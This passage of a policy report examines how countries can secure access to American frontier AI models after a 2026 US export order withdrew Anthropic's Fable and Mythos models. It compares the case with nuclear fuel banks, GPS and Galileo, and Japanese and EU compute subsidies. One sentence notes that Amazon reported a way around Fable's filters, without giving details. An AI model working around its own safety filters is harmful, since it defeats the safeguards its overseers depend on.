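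The government gave critics reason to suspect favouritism. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and after the order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had held the interagency review they believed the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no such review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

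### Reactions abroad

G7 leaders were due to meet in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said there that it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. He also discussed with the other leaders and the companies' chiefs whether allies could get the strongest models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

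Macron's warning is plausible, since a supplier is worth less to a bank or a ministry if its service could stop overnight. In the short run, though, European customers who left Anthropic would face the same export law with its closest rivals, which are also in the United States.

The European Commission said that American controls should not be discriminatory. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it was withdrawn. Few of these politicians asked whether the model had been dangerous. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held on the day Macron spoke, also found that the reaction abroad was mainly about an American "kill switch".

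### Was it a one-off?

One can fairly argue that the June withdrawal proves little. The order covered two new models from one company, which was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, and both sides settled within three weeks. The government had reason to settle, because a long ban would have shaken confidence in American AI. Sacks said from the start that he hoped Fable would return quickly. Even if an outage like this happened every year, users would lose access to the newest model only about 5% of the time.

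An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had set up an explicitly voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Lawyers at HSF Kramer doubt that the review is voluntary in practice, because the government can impose export controls on a company overnight.

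OpenAI's next release supports them. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limit without sending a letter, and OpenAI had no feud with the administration that would explain the request. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks.

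The US government has not explained the system since. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes it as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Foreign buyers therefore cannot look up which models need review, how long review takes, or who counts as a trusted partner.

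For foreign customers, a delayed release is now probably a more likely interruption than a sudden withdrawal. A delay doesn't disrupt existing systems, because nobody has built anything on the model yet, and a company that wants help with its paperwork can easily wait a few weeks. The wait matters more to security teams. If American banks can search their software with a new model a month before foreign banks can, the foreign banks go that month with flaws in their software that others already know how to find.

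## Guaranteed supply: nuclear fuel and access to frontier models

Only the US government could have promised Fable's foreign users uninterrupted access. Governments have made similar promises before, most relevantly for reactor fuel. The suppliers hoped that customers who could count on deliveries would not build plants that can make both fuel and bomb material.

### Three reserves of reactor fuel

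Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to between 3 and 5%. A bomb needs around 90%, which the same plant can reach after fairly small changes. A country that builds a plant only to secure its fuel supply therefore also acquires the hardest part of a weapons programme. A 2007 British paper, quoted in Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (2010), argued that having fewer enrichment plants reduces the risk of proliferation.

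Fear of being cut off gives a country an honest reason to enrich. Three reserves now exist to remove that reason:

| Reserve | Stock of low-enriched uranium | Open since | Who approves a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| International bank at Oskemen, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | 2019 | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, Siberia | 120 tonnes | 2011 | Head of the IAEA |
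| American Assured Fuel Supply, South Carolina | About 230 tonnes | 2011 | US energy secretary |

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, owns the bank in Kazakhstan. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that donors pledged $150 million to cover its costs until 2036, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The bank's 90 tonnes would fill the core of one large reactor, and all three reserves together would fill about five of the world's roughly 440. They can be this small because they protect a single customer whose suppliers refuse to sell to it, but they would do little in a general shortage.

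The IAEA sets five conditions that a country must meet to draw on its bank. Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the country's supply, and it must have failed to buy fuel from companies or other governments. It must have a full safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The latest inspection report must have found no diversion, and the agency's 35-member board must have no open question about the country's compliance. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without permission.

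Deliveries from the bank would be slow. The first shipment into it took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train, and the uranium is in a chemical form that other factories must turn into fuel rods. The delay matters little for reactors, because they run for a year or more between refuellings and operators can see a shortage coming. Users of Anthropic's models, by contrast, lost access in June without warning.

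Russia paid for its own reserve, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million. Russia has agreed to release the fuel at the market price if the head of the agency asks for it on behalf of an eligible country. The aim is to keep Russian politics out of the decision, although the fuel is still stored in Russia.

The Energy Department created the American reserve by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium to reactor grade. It sells the fuel only to American companies, which may resell it to foreign customers. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2011), a foreign sale also needs an export licence and the State Department's agreement. The reserve could therefore help a country that Russia had cut off, but not one that the United States had cut off.

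Britain proposed a fourth arrangement that needs no fuel stockpile, and the IAEA approved it in 2011. The supplying country's government promises in advance to allow deliveries. Under the IAEA's model agreement, it may not impose conditions beyond international obligations and its published export licensing standards. If the head of the agency certifies that the customer meets the conditions, the government is legally required to issue the licences. No court could punish it for refusing, but Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that a refusal after certification would look purely political.

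As far as is publicly known, no country has ever drawn on any of these reserves. Nobody has asked for fuel from the Kazakh bank, according to its host plant, as reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The American reserve had received one application by May 2024, which the applicant withdrew as premature, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024). The department adds that a complete interruption of supply has never happened. The market has been reliable enough that nobody has needed the reserves, so nobody knows how well they would work.

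### Why many countries distrusted the bargain

Fuel assurances were meant to give countries a reliable supply so that they would not need to enrich uranium themselves. Under the IAEA's basic principles, countries that use its assurances keep the right to build their own enrichment plants. Yet Ta (2012), a Vietnamese scholar of nonproliferation, found that most people from developing countries at seminars on the fuel banks sincerely believed they would have to give up enrichment. Ta had believed this too, and had written an essay based on it.

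They had grounds for suspicion. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a nuclear agreement with the United States, and some American politicians then wanted every new partner to do the same. In 2011 the main exporting countries tightened their rules on enrichment technology. Ta asked who could assure customers that the suppliers would not later tighten the rules of the fuel banks too. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, insisted on an "inalienable right" to a full national fuel cycle. Yudin (2010) concluded in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that distrust was the central obstacle, and that the technical and legal questions could all be solved in time.

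The United States had also been an unreliable supplier to its own allies. In 1974 it ran short of enrichment capacity, canceled some foreign contracts and stopped signing new ones for about five years. The 1975 *Memorandum From David Elliott of the National Security Council Staff* listed the consequences. Brazil was about to sign a multibillion-dollar nuclear deal with West Germany, Britain had moved enrichment contracts to the Soviet Union, and France was building a large enrichment plant.

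New American rules then drove away more customers, though they interrupted no deliveries. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, and West German utilities began cancelling their contracts within a year. A letter from the U.S. Department of Energy (1979) reports that one utility had no complaint about quality or schedules but worried that export licences might no longer arrive on time. The utilities moved to a European supplier, Urenco. The department suggested a rolling export licence that always covered the next five years, to match the rolling five-year requirements in one of its standard contracts.

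Fifty years later, the United States imports most of its enriched uranium. Outdated American plants were a major reason, but customers who doubted American supply also helped fund competing suppliers.

The United Arab Emirates, the best candidate for a country that the reserves persuaded not to enrich, made that choice a decade before the Kazakh bank opened. It now runs four reactors with no enrichment plant, and it bought their fuel on the market from several suppliers. Iran, the country that worried the banks' sponsors most, was ineligible because of its safeguards violations. Iranian officials also resented that Iran had helped to finance the French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received any fuel from it. Harvey thinks the banks probably reassure countries that only want electricity and have no effect on those that want prestige or the option of a bomb.

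In AI, access to a model over the internet resembles nuclear fuel, while the weights and the ability to train them resemble the enrichment plant. A supplier that sells only access keeps control of the more dangerous item. But nobody can stockpile a model's answers the way the bank in Kazakhstan stockpiles fuel, so an AI guarantee has to be closer to the British promise not to block supply than to a fuel bank.

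### What the United States has promised buyers of AI

American policy on AI exports has so far dealt mainly with chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a framework for AI diffusion that sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the 18 close allies in the first tier, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could buy almost none.

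Every other country was in the second tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 accelerators through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward these limits, and approved companies could buy far more. First-tier cloud companies seeking general permission to build abroad could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country. The administration also required licences to send the weights of the strongest closed models to most of the world, but not to let the models answer requests from foreign users.

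The second tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, as well as Switzerland, Israel and India. A German company could therefore buy chips freely while a Polish one faced a quota. The rule gave first-tier buyers something close to an assurance, but it was unilateral. Buyers had signed no agreement that gave them a claim when the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

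The Trump administration preferred to promote sales. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries. The packages that the department selects can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, though the companies must still obey export law. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that buyers decide how the systems are configured, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services stay under American control. The programme reduces the seller's financial risk but not the buyer's risk that the US government will change its policy.

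During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. According to news reports, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips would be sold there each year, about a fifth to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the Emirates agreed to prevent the chips from being diverted, to align their security rules with American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

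Commerce controls the pace by issuing licences in batches. G42 waited until November 2025 for permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips, about a third of the yearly number first reported, and the permission came with security and reporting conditions. Washington can therefore stop the next delivery without breaking any agreement. The Emirates have some protection because chips that have already arrived keep running, and because the government can respond to a halt in licences by slowing its investment in the United States, which is on a scale few other countries could offer.

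### What companies promise governments

Developers and cloud companies also make agreements directly with governments. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme that offers countries local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their needs. It has announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Britain and elsewhere. Britain has signed legally non-binding memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on using AI in public services. The US and British governments signed a wider technology agreement in September 2025, which is also non-binding. Leicht writes in *Import Imperatives* that much of the US-British agreement pointed in the right direction, and he regrets that it has stalled. He also notes that most of OpenAI's country projects are too limited to supply a whole economy.

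Microsoft has made the most specific promise about a cut-off. In April 2025 it told European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and that it would keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners could use them if necessary. This protects a ministry's email and files better than most contracts do, but it covers only Microsoft's own services. It did not cover Fable, which Microsoft did not own and had to remove in June along with everyone else.

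| Arrangement | What the supplier promises | What happens if supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion framework, 2025 | Chip purchases by tier, set by regulation | Buyers have no claim; the next administration dropped it within four months |
| American AI Exports Program | Federal finance and help for American sellers | Buyers have only their contracts with the companies |
| US–Emirati arrangement | Large chip sales, licence by licence | Installed chips keep running; the Emirates can hold back investment |
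| Company agreements | Local data centres, adapted products, cooperation | Most contracts excuse a supplier that obeys a government order |

### Three risks for a country that imports AI

Leicht ranks the dangers of importing AI by severity because each needs a different defence. The mildest is overcharging, where a supplier raises its prices or keeps its best model for other customers, as an ordinary software company might. A customer can defend itself by staying able to switch suppliers, which requires data centre contracts that do not tie the buildings to one developer's models, and software that works with several models.

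A supplier may also cut deliveries to raise prices, as oil producers do, or to free scarce chips for training and domestic customers. Leicht considers this very difficult to prevent, since the supplier can always blame a technical problem that the contract does not cover. He recommends buying from many providers in different places, such as the Gulf, Norway and local data centres. A contract could also require a supplier that runs short to cut deliveries to all its customers by the same proportion. American commercial law already requires sellers of goods who run short to share what they have fairly among their customers, though that rule probably does not apply to online services.

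The worst case is a complete cut-off, like Russia's with gas. Leicht calls this a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's reputation and its companies' business for years. He advises countries to run their most sensitive applications in their own secure data centres and to work with trusted allies to keep a slightly weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, in business as a joint fallback. He warns that trying to replace everything would leave a country "broke by the time wartime comes around".

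The June withdrawal was milder than the cut-off Leicht describes, which probably makes it a better guide to the future. Washington blocked two models and left the others running, which did it much less harm than a total ban would have, and a government will use a measure like that more readily than a ruinous one. Defences against lesser risks also fail here. A bank that can switch between three American developers is well protected against overcharging, but Washington can stop all three from supplying it.

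### Assured access in return for safety commitments

Five days after the withdrawal, participants in a Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University workshop on AI sovereignty discussed a bargain like the one for reactor fuel. According to Stanford FSI, the reasoning was that many countries can do most of what they want with "good enough" models but would still like the best ones for a few demanding purposes, so the United States could promise them that access in exchange for commitments on safety and security.

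The participants saw three obstacles. First, many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust they can rely on a promise only if they have the leverage to enforce it. Second, the bargain would work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what others could offer. Third, catastrophic risks from AI do not seem urgent in much of the world, where governments worry more about jobs and development. A country may also be able to use its leverage only once, because a partner denied a mineral or a market will then look for alternatives.

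The fuel banks suggest a fourth difficulty, because their sponsors got them approved by asking for almost nothing new. Nearly every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had a duty to accept the safeguards, and when Britain tried to add stricter inspections to its scheme, the requirement was dropped. Countries have no equivalent set of duties for AI, so every safety condition would be a new demand. The more the United States asked for, the fewer countries would sign up, until only a few close allies were left, who would probably behave responsibly anyway.

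Supporters can fairly reply that a modest bargain is still worth having. Even the fuel banks' minimum conditions require a customer to guard the uranium and account for it. An AI customer could similarly agree to protect its accounts from theft, report misuse and keep embargoed users out. These commitments would demand little of the customer, and they address Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason for the June order, the fear that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.

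### Testing a contract against June 2026

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts negotiated access guarantees first in its strategy for countries that depend on foreign models. Suppose Washington had signed such a guarantee with an ally before June, with four clauses providing for published criteria, notice, an exemption for allied users, and remedies.

The clause on criteria can use the British wording for reactor fuel, so that Washington may interrupt access only under licensing standards it has already published. Lutnick's letter would have clearly breached this clause, because Commerce had no published standard for access to models and its earlier guidance said that using software over the internet was not an export. But no government would sign without an exception for national security, and officials would have invoked it that Friday. The clause would therefore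 depend on how narrowly the exception was written. If it covered only models that gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's later tests would have been strong evidence against the order. A neutral body would have had to run those tests within days, and the UK's AI Security Institute could have done so if the order had not also cut off its access.

A notice period would have helped least. With 72 hours' warning, customers would have kept Fable until Monday evening and could have moved their work in an orderly way. But if the danger had been real, attackers would have had the same three days and a public hint that a weakness existed. Any sensible contract would let a government skip the notice period in an emergency, and officials believed they were facing one. It is more useful for the supplier to promise that whenever it withdraws a model, at least one earlier model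 will stay available for, say, six months. Claude Opus 4.8 served as the fallback in June, but only because Lutnick had not named it in the letter.

The exemption for allies would have made the most difference, but only if the two governments had drawn up a list of users in advance. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check nationalities in 90 minutes. A list of approved hospitals, banks and security agencies, each with verified accounts, would have let it keep serving them. Commerce did much the same two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5's American partners. The government also had little reason to cut off any of the Mythos partners, because Amazon had reported a way around Fable's filters and these partners already had a version with fewer filters.

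Commerce could issue such a list as a standing licence, renewed every year to cover several years ahead, as the Energy Department proposed for reactor fuel in 1979. Washington could still revoke it, but an official would have to strike out named allied hospitals, which is harder to do quickly than sending one letter that covers all foreigners.

Remedies against the company would have been small. A bank that paid $10 million a year for a withdrawn model would have got back about $490,000 for 18 days if its contract required a full refund. The usual terms provide no refund, but even this one would not cover the losses from a serious failure in the bank's own work. A larger penalty would be unfair to a developer that had only obeyed the law, and the developer would pass the cost on in its prices.

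Remedies against the US government would matter more and are harder to obtain. American courts rarely let anyone sue over a national security decision, and the government does not accept that international trade judges can review its security claims. An ally would have to rely on reciprocity. The agreement could suspend the ally's own commitments, such as investing in American data centres or favouring American suppliers, for as long as the interruption lasted. This works for the Emirates, whose investment is worth a great deal. A smaller country would do better to sign as part of a group, so that cutting off one member would put the whole group's business at risk.

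So a good contract would have kept allied security teams at work through June but helped ordinary customers much less. It would also have depended on the US government being willing to keep its commitments.

### GPS and Galileo

Even a promise that the supplier keeps may not stop its allies from building an alternative. The US military developed the Global Positioning System (GPS), and in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan announced that civilians would be able to use it for free. For years the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so positions could be off by about 100 metres.

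Washington then strengthened its assurance. In 1996 it committed to providing the civilian GPS signal worldwide, continuously and without fees. It stopped blurring the signal in May 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to blur it at all. Giving up that ability made the commitment much more convincing, and no American offer on AI provides nearly as strong an assurance.

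The European Union built its own system anyway. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999. In December 2001 the US deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers objecting to it, and President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal. European governments approved the funding three months later. Private investors dropped out in 2007, so taxpayers bore nearly all the cost, which has passed €10 billion. Galileo's first services began in 2016.

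Galileo's supporters had several motives, including contracts for European industry. But their argument about control did not depend on the United States having broken its word. GPS belonged to a foreign military that could still jam the signal over a chosen region in a war, and Europeans had no say in when it would do so. After June, a European government can make the same argument about frontier models and cite a recent example. An American assurance would probably reduce the demand for domestic alternatives without ending it.

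Galileo is much easier to build than a frontier model, however. A satellite lasts more than a decade, and most users don't need accuracy better than a metre or so. A model falls behind within months, and Leicht thinks that no country besides the United States and China has the capital, energy and chips to keep up. The closest affordable equivalent to Galileo is a fallback that is good enough for essential work. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that even a modest amount of shared computing power would make dependence reversible. Countries that could keep their essential services running through a cut-off could negotiate the terms on which they regained access.

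GPS and Galileo also turned out to work best together. An agreement in 2004 made their signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their receivers kept using GPS. Software that could switch models as easily would give an importing country much of the same protection, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

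## Domestic capacity by law and subsidy: Japan and the European Union

Japan and the European Union now spend public money on AI data centres to avoid relying on services that a foreign government could interfere with. Europe paid for Galileo for much the same reason, although GPS was free. Japan started funding data centres earlier than the EU and has published its rules in detail, so its policy shows more clearly what such spending provides.

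### How Japan designates a critical product

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the Japanese government designate "specified critical products", which are goods the country depends on heavily and might lose access to. In April 2025 there were twelve, with a total budget of ¥2.38 trillion (about $15 billion at ¥155 to the dollar), according to the Cabinet Office's *特定重要物資の安定供給確保の取組について* (2025). They include fertiliser, natural gas, antibiotics, semiconductors and cloud programs, which are the software behind computing services that companies sell over the internet.

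The ministries pay companies to stockpile fertiliser, and they support a plan to keep a surplus of liquefied natural gas available. Cloud services cannot be stored, so the money for cloud programs goes to software development and computers.

Japan's industry ministry, METI, had to show that cloud programs were important, that Japan relied too much on outside suppliers for them, and that the supply might fail. METI made that case in its official policy for these programs, *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて電子計算機（入出力装置を含む。）を他人の情報処理の用に供するシステムに用いるプログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023). Companies with their main operations in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. METI feared that they would leave the business and that Japan would lose its cloud engineers as a result. A foreign provider might then stop its service and halt its customers' operations,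 or outsiders might gain access to Japanese data that Japan could not protect.

The law covers AI accelerators indirectly. The designated product is software, and METI treats advanced computers as the equipment that produces it. When METI approved the first large group of AI projects, it said in *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) that a shortage of generative AI services could have an enormous impact on the country.

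A company that wants support sends METI a plan for securing supply. If the minister approves it, the company can apply for a subsidy from NEDO, a government technology agency. Under the rules METI revised in February 2024, a company had to install at least 0.75 exaflops of computing power by September 2025, or 7.5 exaflops by March 2028. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. At the precision METI uses, an H100 delivers just under a thousandth of an exaflop, so the minimums equal about 760 and 7,600 H100s. The company must also plan for at least 100 customers, manage the service from Japan, charge less than the market price to help start-ups, and keep operating for at least three years.

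### What the subsidies bought

METI does not list how many chips each company bought, but its rules allow an estimate. According to METI's *クラウドプログラムの安定供給確保に係る供給確保計画の事前申請における留意事項について*, its notes for applicants, the government pays up to half the eligible costs of smaller companies and a third for large ones. Eligible costs cannot exceed ¥7.7 billion per exaflop, or about $49,000 per H100. Dividing each award by the likely rate and then by that ceiling gives the computing power it paid towards:

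| Operator | Maximum subsidy, 2024 | Likely rate | Computing power | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥50.1 billion | half | 13.0 exaflops | 13,200 |
| SoftBank | ¥42.1 billion | a third | 16.4 exaflops | 16,600 |
| KDDI | ¥10.2 billion | a third | 4.0 exaflops | 4,000 |
| Highreso | ¥7.7 billion | half | 2.0 exaflops | 2,000 |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | ¥2.6 billion | uncertain | 0.75–1.0 exaflops | 760–1,000 |
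| GMO Internet | ¥1.9 billion | a third | 0.75 exaflops | 760 |

Several results are round numbers, and GMO's is exactly the minimum, which suggests that METI applied the ceiling. In total, about ¥115 billion ($740 million) supported the equivalent of some 37,000 H100s. The number of physical chips is probably lower, because companies that ordered later got stronger ones. METI let applicants count an unannounced chip as 1.5 to 3 times as powerful as a current one, depending on the year they expected it, so a company could wait for a better chip without losing its subsidy.

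The table leaves out some support. SoftBank had already received up to ¥5.3 billion in 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan*, and METI had approved eleven cloud plans of all kinds by April 2025.

METI gave preference to companies that would serve outside developers. Arab News reported that SoftBank would spend its subsidy on Nvidia chips and let start-ups use the resulting machine. SoftBank (2024) also planned to use the machine within its own group. The company was due to open a wider cloud service in October 2026, with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems in Japanese data centres, according to w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026).

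The Japanese government has also become a customer. Its shared cloud for public bodies used only American providers until November 2023, when the Digital Agency conditionally accepted Sakura. Sakura had until March 2026 to meet all 305 technical requirements, and SAKURA internet (2026) announced that month that the agency had confirmed its selection. This approach was less restrictive than China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres, because Japanese ministries gained a domestic option and kept the American ones. Sakura had to meet the same technical standard as the American providers before it could sell to the government.

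### What operators must do in a crisis

Subsidised operators have few duties in an emergency. METI requires them to have a business continuity plan. If the supply of cloud programs fails, they must "endeavour" to expand their capacity, taking their own business conditions into account. The rules set no order of priority among customers and give the government no claim on the machines. METI can cancel a plan, and NEDO can then demand its money back, but it would be hard to prove that an operator had not tried.

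Parliament strengthened the Economic Security Promotion Act on 10 June 2026 (Cabinet Secretariat, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*, 2026). Two days later, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The amended act adds a general duty to try to cooperate in securing supplies, and lets ministers ask companies for help when a disruption threatens. It also extends support to services needed to supply critical products (Cabinet Office, *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について*, 2026). Government advisers worried that requests for help might burden companies too much (Cabinet Secretariat, *サプライチェーン強靱化に向けた更なる措置*, 2026).

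METI can also fall back on a stronger power. If companies cannot be expected to secure the supply of a critical product themselves, and storing it would be unprofitable for them, the state can stockpile it or take other measures. METI's policy applies this power to the computers used to develop cloud programs, so the ministry could build a state compute reserve without a new law, although there is no public sign that it plans to.

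Japan could also have made the subsidies conditional on a right to take over the machines in an emergency. The subsidies came to about $20,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At the rents assumed earlier for an American reserve, such a right would cost $1,750 to $3,500 per chip a year, or at most $10,500 over the three years that operators must keep running. Japan paid nearly twice that without getting the right. The right might have discouraged some of the start-ups for which METI wanted cheap machines, but start-ups mostly use them to train models, and a training job can usually stop for a week and resume.

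### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025 as a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private money that companies had said they would invest. The plan included a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. The EU's largest existing supercomputer, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000.

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 gigafactory proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. But the law governing EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its members, did not provide for sites that large, and governments amended it only in January 2026. The EU can now pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the host countries must at least match its share. Private investors pay the rest and own the site, while the public funders receive computing time. At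 $45,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $4.5 billion, of which the EU and the host countries would pay about $1.5 billion, or a third, the same rate Japan offers large companies.

The Commission had hoped to open the formal competition in 2025, but it slipped into 2026. A site that wins support will still take 18 to 24 months to build, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to open before late 2027. National governments have their own programmes, including a €5 billion federal package for AI in Germany. Chatham House notes that Germany's plans for sovereign AI depend on coordination with other EU members.

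No European company makes an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's, so the EU could not sensibly require European chips even if it wanted to.

### European chip and cloud laws

The EU's Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, was meant to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private investment. In April 2025 the EU's auditors said it was very unlikely to reach that target and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg a few months later. A plant led by TSMC is going ahead in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make chips for cars and industrial machines, not AI accelerators.

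However, the act's crisis rule is stronger than Japan's. Once EU governments declare a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can order certain subsidised factories to fill orders for essential sectors first, at a fair price. The EU has no equivalent for computing power. Including a similar condition in the first gigafactory contracts would cost little, but operators would probably demand payment to accept it later.

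In April 2025 the Commission also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act. It was meant to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits, and to set common rules on when public bodies should use secure European clouds. The proposal was delayed until 2026, as was a planned revision of the Chips Act. The European Parliament and national governments usually need well over a year to agree on laws like these, so neither is likely to apply before late 2027.

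France has the strictest ownership rule so far. To get its SecNumCloud security label, a cloud provider must prove that it is beyond the reach of non-European law. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider, and together such shareholders may not hold more than 39%. The European Commission used a softer test in October 2025, when it invited bids for €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions and scored the bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty. An American company can compete under that test if it gives up enough control, but the French cap excludes it however secure its service is.

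### The four thresholds

Whether any of this is enough depends on its purpose. One way to judge is against Leicht's four goals for domestic compute, which he calls thresholds. His essay gives no chip counts for them, but the counts can be roughly estimated.

| Threshold | Rough need | Japan's subsidised capacity | Five EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | A few thousand accelerators | Enough | More than enough |
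| All domestic inference | 800,000 H100s for Japan, 4 million for the EU | About 5% | Less than half |
| Specialised training | About 2,000 accelerators | Enough | More than enough |
| Frontier training | 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Under 1% | About 17% |

The first row is based on the Pentagon's Maven system, which peaked at 20 billion tokens a day. On generous assumptions, about 6,000 accelerators could have handled that load. The third row is based on DeepSeek, which used 2,048 chips for the final training run of V3.

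The second row assumes that a country needs AI chips in proportion to its economy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026. Japan accounts for between 3 and 4% of the world economy, and the EU for about a sixth. The comparison overstates the need because some of these chips will train models rather than run them, but understates it because it ignores chips sold before 2026. Five gigafactories filled with Nvidia's B300s would match about 1.7 million H100s, or four weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output. Leicht estimated in 2025 that the gigafactories and France's separate projects would hold perhaps 2% of the world's AI compute.

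The fourth row is based on *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which estimates what a group of middle powers would have to spend to build a frontier model together. Leicht wrote it just after the withdrawal of Fable, having previously dismissed the idea. He puts the total at about $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for chips and secure data centres, which would need five to six gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy roughly half of the existing AI companies in these countries. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members because he expects Japan, Britain and South Korea to stay close to Washington. He warns that his numbers could be far off, though probably not by a factor of ten. The EU's €20 billion fund is about a twentieth of his total.

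Leicht's complaint that governments buy chips without choosing a threshold applies to the gigafactories. The Commission says they are for frontier training, meaning the next generation of very large models, but their size suits specialised training. The 500,000 chips are spread over five sites, so they cannot easily train one model together, and a specialised model needs only a small part of one site.

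Japan's plan is better matched to its budget than the EU's. Its subsidies give local developers enough computing power to train their own models cheaply, and did so before construction began on the first EU gigafactory. But METI justified the spending by the risk that foreign cloud services might stop, and 37,000 H100s would replace only a small part of those services.

### Who runs the data centres

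A foreign government may have power over a data centre through the company that runs it, even if the centre is on national territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, measured how often this happens. To find projects in 193 countries, they first asked an AI search tool the same question about each, and they checked every result by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They recorded who would operate each one and weighted the projects by investment because few owners publish their computing power.

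| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not known | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but theirs are the largest and account for about three-quarters of the investment where the operator is known. Every AI project with available chip information had at least some American-designed chips.

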